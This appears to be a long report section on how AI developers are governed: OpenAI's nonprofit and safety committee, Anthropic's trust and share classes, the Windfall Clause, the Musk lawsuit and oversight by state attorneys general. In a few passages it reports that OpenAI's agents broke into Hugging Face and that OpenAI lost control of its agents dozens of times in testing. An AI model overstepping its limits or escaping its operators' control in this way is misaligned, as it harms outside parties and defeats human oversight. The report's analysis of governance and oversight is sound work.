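*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes rules that OpenAI adopted after the July break-in. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must argue in writing, with evidence, that a model is safe. OpenAI also reviews a model before employees may use it and again before release. These reviews address part of the gap that the break-in exposed.

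Both pauses, though short, were real setbacks for a company in a close race. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause. California was investigating the break-in by early September, and another incident could have driven away customers or led to new laws. A company with no nonprofit above it might have done the same.

Other events make OpenAI look less willing to hear bad news. On October 9 it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.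 He replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

By then David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the firings, because a company can use confidentiality rules either to punish leaks legitimately or to silence critics. Either way, the effect on the Foundation could be serious, because directors who meet a few times a year depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong. In 2023, for example, senior staff's doubts about Altman reached the board. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

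The report card also counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. It says this happened over roughly two years, so some of the teams were dissolved before the agreements with the states and cannot be evidence that the new structure failed. It gives more weight to the recent loss of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI dissolved shortly before the break-in. The critics also object that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its published mission statement. That may have little legal effect, because the mission that binds the nonprofit's directors is the one in its certificate of incorporation.

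### Decisions that can be traced to the nonprofit

The nonprofit's board clearly made a few decisions itself. It dismissed Altman and then took him back. It approved the exchange of the nonprofit's claim on profits above the cap for ordinary stock. Since then it has appointed directors and made grants. Of these decisions, appointing Christiano is the best evidence of independence, but the Foundation itself linked his appointment to its commitments to the two states, and it appointed him while the company was under heavy criticism.

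In none of these cases did the nonprofit make a lasting decision that required the company to give up something valuable. There is no public sign that the safety committee ordered either of the 2026 pauses. Christiano may have had some influence on the second pause, which began eleven days after he joined the committee, but the first came before he arrived.

The lack of a public veto is weak evidence of whether the committee constrains releases. Suppose the committee would block one release in ten. Managers who knew this would delay or fix the doubtful models before asking for approval, and the committee would never have to block anything. A committee that would approve every release would leave the same record. Better evidence would be how often the committee asked for more work, how long those requests delayed releases, and whether managers had wanted to go ahead.

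The memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish any of this. The company must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission, and California's officials can question members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior managers every quarter. State officials may therefore know much more than the public about how the committee behaves. There is no public record of the nonprofit using its legal power over safety since 2025.

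### What a stock market listing would change

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It announced the filing on June 8 because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

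OpenAI may have delayed its IPO for financial as well as safety reasons. It had hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors had cut their commitments during a fall in AI stocks. Altman spoke before those cuts, but a company that doubts it will get a good price has a financial reason to delay going public.

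A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The Foundation would still appoint the directors, and the company would need its approval for a takeover, so the hostile bidder in Hart and Zingales's theory could not succeed by persuading small shareholders to sell. The company also needs the Foundation's consent to create most new kinds of stock with a vote on directors. Some Class B stock is exempt, and the memorandum does not explain what vote its holders have. The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but does not say the same of its power to remove them, which leaves open whether future shareholders could remove directors too.

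Listing would also make OpenAI easier to oversee in some ways. A listed company has to disclose significant dealings with its directors' other businesses, so more details of the Cerebras contract and similar deals would become public. The Foundation could sell shares more easily and use the money to hire staff and make grants.

The pressure on the directors would grow, however, because everyone could see how much a cautious decision reduced the company's value. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion and its share price falls by 10% when the safety committee halts a release. If the Foundation owns a little under 24% of the company, it loses nearly $30 billion on paper, about 700 times what it gave away in 2025. Employees would lose a similar amount if they still owned a similar share. The directors are not allowed to consider those losses in safety decisions, but they would still face pressure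 from employees, who prevailed over the board after it fired Sam Altman in 2023.

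## The case that competition and capital matter more: AI developers compared

OpenAI's employees and its largest supplier got its board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023, when the company still capped its investors' profits. People who think competition and capital matter more than such caps would expect the same at any leading developer. They argue that a company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars, hire scarce researchers and keep pace with rivals will act commercially, whatever the rules on who may keep its profits.

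### Bills that come before profit

Suppose a charity and an ordinary company each owe $20 billion for computing next year. The charity's directors don't want a profit, but they still need $20 billion from customers, lenders or investors, and they will struggle to get it if a rival releases a better model first. A limit on profit affects only what is left after the bills are paid, and a fast-growing developer may have no profit for years.

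*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the amended documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. The company, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss. It had also committed to $895.4 billion of computing, about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Anthropic presumably has many years to pay, but it will have to keep growing to do so.

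Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for chip rent, at 9% interest that is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. A profit cap would not reduce that debt, and directors who wanted to delay a product would have to consider how to repay it.

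Managers may also care more about growth and influence than about money. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and would keep about $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge. But the founders' special voting share lets them keep their say over the company even if they give away 98% of their stock. A founder who mainly wanted to lead the most important company in the world would therefore lose very little from a limit on profit.

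*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that Anthropic's staff and suppliers will push it toward profit, as OpenAI's did. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use venture capital and cloud computing to control AI companies they do not own.

But the need for capital is partly a choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which brought in about $117 billion more. A company with that much cash could survive delaying a product by a few months, but it would find it much harder to stop growing for several years because it has already committed to buying computing power.

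If this view is right, developers with different structures should behave alike whenever caution would lose them customers, staff or capital. They might still differ on matters where they have little to lose.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and public shareholders

Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns. It is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than this legal form because the form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public or give them a reason to care about its interests.

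Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
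| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on most matters, including the directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The trust and the founders can together elect every director, but the trust's own power is more limited. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They give advice, and Anthropic must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring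 a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If they object, they mostly have to rely on the directors they chose.

For part of 2026, directors chosen by the trust were not a majority. The trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of its directors resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break most ties. The trust had the legal power to restore its majority at any time, so the long vacancy suggests that the trustees saw no urgent conflict with management, though it may also mean that they were not watching very closely.

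The trustees' independence has limits too. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might later want a senior job there has some reason not to annoy the company's managers. The four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

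Under the rules described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The shares that give employees this power carry no right to profits, but most employees presumably also own ordinary stock. So the people who could override the trust include those who *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts will push hardest for profit.

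The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain at their company for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board at once, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust has no expiry date and would probably matter more after the founders leave.

Anthropic warned investors that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on the committee that oversees board nominations.

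Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the stock because of Anthropic's public purpose. Perhaps some did, but the November listing still raised a very large sum. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both companies also supply Anthropic.

This is a problem for the strongest form of the competition view, because a developer with huge capital needs kept its investors from controlling it and could still raise money. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, had pressed it to change its structure, and the change removed the cap on their profits. Investors may be willing to give up votes but not the largest returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that support the point about votes, showing that 41% of American companies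 that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. If investors do draw this distinction, competition for capital threatens profit caps more than special arrangements for control.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation with no trust or nonprofit above it. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

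DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power by then. Google already owned the laboratory and would have been giving up control of it while still paying for its research. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their structures before they needed their largest investments. DeepMind's experience suggests that founders who want an unusual structure should agree on it before they sell the company, but it doesn't show how DeepMind would have behaved under the structure its founders wanted.

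Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change did not directly increase investors' returns, because nothing had capped them. Competition may have made even a mild duty unattractive, or Musk may have thought the status was not worth the trouble, since he already controlled the company and could have pursued a public purpose without it.

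### The AI Now comparison

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to examine whether their legal structures affect what they do. Lévesque wrote the study for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of large technology companies. The three companies are useful to compare because they all promise to benefit humanity but have different legal structures. OpenAI has also changed its structure twice.

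Lévesque concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", and attributes this largely to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces companies to keep raising money. The competition view predicts this result, which Lévesque reached by comparing the companies' conduct as well as their legal documents.

The conclusion is stronger than a comparison of three companies can support. Suppose a mission-focused structure doubles the chance that a company delays a risky release, from 20% to 40%. Two companies have that structure, one does not, and each faces one such decision. All three would make the same choice about 32% of the time. If the structure had no effect and each company had a 20% chance of delaying, they would make the same choice about 52% of the time. An observer who saw them act alike should therefore become only somewhat more confident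 that structure makes no difference. More decisions would help, but decisions by the same company a few months apart are hardly independent.

The companies also chose their structures, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would behave without its trust or how Google would behave with one. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they created the trust, and they might have run an ordinary corporation in much the same way. Their beliefs could therefore explain the difference if Anthropic turned out to be more careful than Google. If it turned out to be no more careful, the trust might still have kept it from becoming less careful as it grew.

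Similar conduct can be a sign that a limit works, because the limited firm may influence its rivals. Before they converted, the dominant Blue Cross plans seem to have held down their rivals' premiums as well as their own. A cautious AI developer might set a standard that customers and regulators come to expect of everyone. Developers would then behave alike, but more carefully than if the cautious one had never existed. The least careful company could also lead the others to be less careful.

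The comparison also tests limits on profit only indirectly. Of the three companies, only OpenAI ever had a profit cap, and it no longer does. The study is therefore better evidence about public missions and special boards than about what a cap would do if investors were close to reaching it.

### Decisions that cost money

Developers sometimes turn down revenue. Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became far better known. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, when its annualized revenue was about $5 billion.

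These decisions are hard to explain if competition leaves developers no choice, but they do not show that Anthropic's structure led to them. In 2022 the trust did not yet elect any directors, so holding back Claude must have been the founders' own decision. The ban on Chinese-controlled companies also fitted Amodei's views on national security and may have pleased some American customers. The people in charge probably made both decisions because they believed in them and the company could afford them.

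Anthropic has become less willing to act alone as the race has tightened. In February 2026, it dropped its 2023 promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that such a promise made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the October filing, that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

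This is the clearest evidence for the competition view, because a company with a public purpose and no obligation to maximize profit gave competition as its reason. But this does not mean Anthropic was putting money first, since the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue. A charity with no interest in profit could reason the same way, and so could a company looking for an excuse. Only the charity, however, would be eager to accept if rivals offered to slow down together.

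Some insiders think the pressure affects more than formal promises. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure there to set aside what mattered most. Mowshowitz criticizes the filing for playing down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company selling stock has a reason to play down both, though it also has a legal duty to warn investors about risks.

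In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says she expects the real test to come when benefiting the public is costly. She wonders whether developers will loosen their safeguards as competition grows from Chinese models that answer almost anything. The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller and offer little guidance.

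### The Windfall Clause

If competition is the main obstacle to limiting profit, a limit that costs developers almost nothing during the race might survive better. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes one. A developer would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donations would be used to benefit humanity, for instance by helping people who had lost their jobs to automation.

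The size of the donation depends on the developer's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the developer donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
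| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It donates 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The donations total $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

The owners keep at least half of every extra dollar, so unlike an investor who has reached a profit cap, they would always gain from earning more. The clause should therefore discourage investment less than a cap would, but it also leaves the owners with a strong reason to pursue enormous profits. It changes who receives the money but does little to make a developer more careful.

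A promise of this kind looks cheap when a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues gave a company in 2019 a 1% chance of reaching those profits and then owing $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. (Discounting the same payments to 2019 in the usual way gives about $1 billion, which is still modest for a large technology company.)

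They also argue that American directors could lawfully sign because the expected cost is low, and courts judge a corporate gift by what it seemed likely to cost when it was made. They compare the commitment to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5 billion. Few people would have thought the options excessive when Facebook was a small company.

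The same reasoning makes the clause harder to adopt later. If a company's chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 10%, the expected cost rises tenfold, even before adjusting for the payments being closer. Shareholders who barely noticed the promise in 2019 might well object now. A public benefit corporation would have more freedom to sign anyway.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing windfall profits might be better overall. They mainly reply that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could go to people in countries that would never receive the tax revenue. They also worry that companies would find ways around the clause. A company in the 20% bracket could save $20 billion by moving $100 billion of profit to an affiliate that had not signed. Health insurers have inflated payments to their own pharmacies for much smaller gains, so the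 clause would need to count the whole corporate group's profits.

No major developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The cost of competing cannot fully explain this, because a signatory would have owed nothing for years and had as much money for computing as its rivals. More likely reasons are that nobody offered developers anything in return and that companies dislike open-ended promises.

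Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has contributed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, so the fund has assets to give away long before any windfall. In O'Keefe and colleagues' 2060 scenario, a 5% claim on profits would provide more than the clause until annual profits reached about $3.4 trillion. At $5 trillion, the fund's share would be $250 billion, roughly half of what the clause would require.

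## Who can enforce the limits

A limit on profit, whether it comes from charity law or from a contract such as the Windfall Clause, does little unless somebody can discover a breach and act on it. Most people harmed by a breach cannot enforce the limit. A nursing home patient or a ChatGPT user, for example, generally has no right to sue when a nonprofit's managers enrich themselves. American law reserves that right for a few officials and people with a formal connection to the organization.

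| Who | What they can see | What they can win | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Whatever notices, meetings and subpoenas produce | Court orders that block a deal, recover a charity's money or remove directors | Limited staff, and organizations that resist |
| IRS | Tax returns, and the books in an audit | Penalty taxes, or loss of the tax exemption | High pay is lawful if comparable employers pay as much |
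| Nonprofit director | Board papers | Removal of another director | Loses the right on leaving the board |
| Shareholder of a public benefit corporation | Company filings and some internal records | An order that directors weigh the public purpose | Courts defer to directors |
| Donor | Mostly public information | Enforcement of the terms of a gift | Has to prove there were terms, and sue in time |

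### State attorneys general

Shareholders can sue managers who take an ordinary company's money. A charity has no shareholders, so the state attorney general acts on the public's behalf. In California, this power extends to out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, according to the California Attorney General's October 2025 memorandum with OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over its restructuring. California's attorney general also has ten years to sue over a charity's assets, while most private claims expire much sooner.

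States vary greatly in how well they use such powers. In the health insurance conversions, California recovered billions of dollars for charity and Nevada recovered very little. There is more systematic evidence from hospitals, where Lewellen and colleagues found that the strength of oversight explains much of the gap in takeovers between struggling nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. The capacity to enforce the rules therefore affects who ends up running a hospital. More oversight may not always be better for patients, since an official who can stop a sale may keep out a bad buyer or protect bad managers.

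Even a well-staffed office depends on the organization it oversees for information. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company on November 16. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents.

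No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, they lower the value of the memorandum, which already included a promise to give the attorney general regular meetings and timely information.

Bonta brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. A limit on profit might be expected to prevent such conduct, but California can seek an order against it without proving that OpenAI betrayed a charitable mission. One drawback is that any penalty the Foundation has to pay will come out of a charity's money.

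### The tax on excess benefits

The IRS can also impose penalty taxes on insiders who receive too much from a charity, who must also return the excess with interest. Directors and other managers who knowingly approve the payment owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction. If a charity overpaid its chief executive by $50 million, the chief executive would owe at least $12.5 million under the 25% tax, and the managers who knowingly approved the payment would owe a total of $20,000.

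A charity can make its pay much harder to challenge by taking three steps:

1. A board or committee approves the pay in advance, without anyone who has a conflict of interest.
2. Before deciding, it collects figures on what similar organizations, including for-profit companies, pay for similar work.
3. It records the reasons for its decision at the time.

The IRS then has to presume the pay is reasonable unless it can produce evidence that outweighs the charity's figures. Suppose a nonprofit laboratory pays its chief scientist $40 million a year and has evidence that three rivals pay between $35 million and $60 million for the same job. To challenge the salary, the IRS would have to show that the jobs were not comparable.

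The tax also has gaps. It does not apply to a fixed salary in a first contract with someone who was not already an insider, so a laboratory can recruit a rival's researcher on those terms without triggering it. It does cover benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls, where control means holding more than half of the stock by votes or value. The OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI's stock by value but chooses the directors, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the tax covers pay at the company. The tax does not cover investors without substantial influence over the charity, so the IRS could do little about a company that paid such an investor more than a profit cap allowed.

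### Directors and shareholders

Directors see more than any official does, but they can lose the right to act on what they see. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) argued that only a current director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a California court to remove a nonprofit's director. On that reading, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who took part in dismissing Sam Altman in 2023, would have lost this right when they left the board days later. A board could therefore remove a possible plaintiff by forcing out a dissenting director.

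Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to weigh its public purpose. Delaware requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other large holders could sue. Once OpenAI lists its stock, $2 million will be enough. Anthropic has already listed, so its shareholders need only $2 million in stock, which was about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

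A campaign group could afford to buy enough stock to sue, though it generally could not challenge decisions that directors made before it bought the stock. The case would also be hard to win, because Delaware's courts will accept almost any decision that is informed and disinterested, as the MPower ruling illustrates. Most other shareholders have little reason to object to high profits, because they benefit from them.

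Nevada, where xAI was a benefit corporation until 2024, instead requires complaints about the public purpose to go through a "benefit enforcement proceeding". A director can bring one, as can stockholders or the company itself, so a director who disagreed with the majority could sue without owning a large block of stock. But neither state allows suits by the people the company is supposed to benefit.

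### Musk v. OpenAI

A donor to a charity usually has no more right to police it than anyone else, unless the gift came with conditions. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million before leaving its board in 2018, tried to show that his gift had conditions. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court, and he later accused Microsoft of helping them. The most important of his 26 original claims was breach of a charitable trust.

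A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Musk said he had paid for a nonprofit that would develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business that made them rich. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that his lawyer compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

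OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had placed no restrictions on his gifts and that nobody had promised to keep the business a nonprofit. They also said he and his cofounders had often discussed creating a for-profit subsidiary (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). OpenAI said it had spent the $38 million "exactly as intended" (Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026)).

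In January 2026, shortly before the trial, Musk changed his demand and asked for the nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of that share he credited to Musk's contributions. For example, if the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's share were 40% and Musk deserved credit for half of that, he would receive $100 billion. Wazzan's final figure was $134 billion, about 3,500 times the $38 million Musk had given. If Musk had invested that money in OpenAI's first capped round instead, he could have received at most $3.8 billion.

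The lawsuit was about money taken from a charity, but granting Musk's January request would have taken far more from it. On April 7 he asked instead for the defendants to return their gains to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, reverse the 2025 recapitalization and supervise OpenAI's future deals. OpenAI objected that the judge had already dismissed his claims on the nonprofit's behalf because he had no standing, or legal right, to bring them. It also pointed out that Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had said he was concerned about earlier restructurings rather than the 2025 deal.

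So a donor in Musk's position could seek money for himself, which would hurt the charity, or seek it for the charity and risk a ruling that only someone else could bring the claim.

The outcome of the three-week trial in Oakland depended on when Musk should have sued. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, so he needed to show that the first claim arose, or that he learned of it, after early August 2021. Musk described three phases of growing suspicion, the last beginning around 2022, but The Ringer (2026) reported that his old tweets and emails suggested he had held much the same view years earlier. OpenAI noted that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the capped-profit company dated from 2019.

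Musk also argued that Microsoft's investment removed the profit caps in 2023, and that the breach was not complete until then. The caps actually lasted until 2025.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They returned the verdict while Wazzan was testifying about remedies. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

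Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached its mission, or whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the verdict "substantive", but The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk said the result created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That also exaggerates the result, since a finding that one donor sued too late does not determine what a charity's managers may do.

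Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reports that his lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May and might also pursue separate antitrust claims. No ruling has been reported since. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge thinks Musk faces a difficult task, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

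The time limit makes profit limits in general harder for donors to enforce. OpenAI created its capped company in 2019, and three years later ChatGPT had not yet come out. A donor who disliked the new structure would have had to sue before there was much money to fight over. Such deadlines are reasonable because investors and employees need to know whether the structure can still be challenged, and Musk was an unusually well-informed donor who could have acted sooner. But most donors would notice a problem only once insiders had become conspicuously rich, and by then it might be too late to sue. This makes the attorney general's ten-year deadline more valuable. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that two attorneys general already oversee the Foundation (KTVU's *Live updates*). That is a fair argument against letting donors interfere, if the officials do their job.

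### Enforcing the 2025 memorandum

California's memorandum has only two parties, the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit. Either can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and ending the agreement requires written consent from both. Employees, donors and campaigners have no role in enforcing it. In the *OpenAI Report Card*, critics concluded that the nonprofit's board was not independent enough. They wrote to Attorney General Rob Bonta in May 2026, but he was free to ignore them. Delaware has its own commitments from OpenAI and would have to enforce those separately.

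The memorandum does not set fines for breaking it. The attorney general would presumably ask the court to order OpenAI to keep its promises, some of which are easier to enforce than others. A judge can count the directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board, but it would be much harder to prove that directors had considered the share price when they made a safety decision.

OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of certain major changes, and the 21 days do not begin until the notice includes all material facts. The attorney general can also hire outside experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, which should help an office that lacks financial specialists.

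California might also be able to reopen the recapitalization. It agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given it accurate information and left out nothing material, and it reserved its other rights. The nonprofit received stock worth $130 billion in exchange for its old claim. If OpenAI turned out to have concealed an estimate valuing that claim at $300 billion, the state could argue that its promise no longer applied. Reversing the exchange would be very disruptive, especially after a stock market listing, when many of the shares would belong to people who had no part in it. A court might find it more practical to give the nonprofit more stock.

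### What the attorneys general won and let go

The two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI and strengthened its authority over safety. In return, they let OpenAI replace the profit cap with stock and accepted overlapping boards.

Bonta defended the result in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He said that after a year-and-a-half investigation, his office had won concessions ensuring that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose and that safety would come first. OpenAI also committed to staying in California.

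That last concession concerns jobs more than charity. According to the memorandum, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and the memorandum's first term keeps both headquarters in California. Bonta sued OpenAI a year later, so the company's importance to the state has not made him unwilling to confront it, though an elected official might well go easier on such an employer.

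The states also had good reasons to settle. In court, they would have had to argue about what OpenAI's charitable mission required, a question no judge had decided. A loss could have left the nonprofit with less control than it got by negotiating, and even a win might have preserved a cap that was driving investors away.

The price is harder to defend. California relied on OpenAI's representation that the exchange was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. Delaware had its own adviser, but the public can't check the result. In the CareFirst case, Maryland's insurance commissioner published his figures, so the public could check them.

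Critics also doubt that directors will use the control the states won. The *OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was "never realistic" to expect directors who serve on both boards to put the mission ahead of profit. Among other conflicts of interest, it lists Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which OpenAI has discussed buying power from. A House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its stock. Neither the committee nor the regulator is responsible for enforcing a charity's mission, but their inquiries could uncover facts that California and Delaware would need to enforce it.

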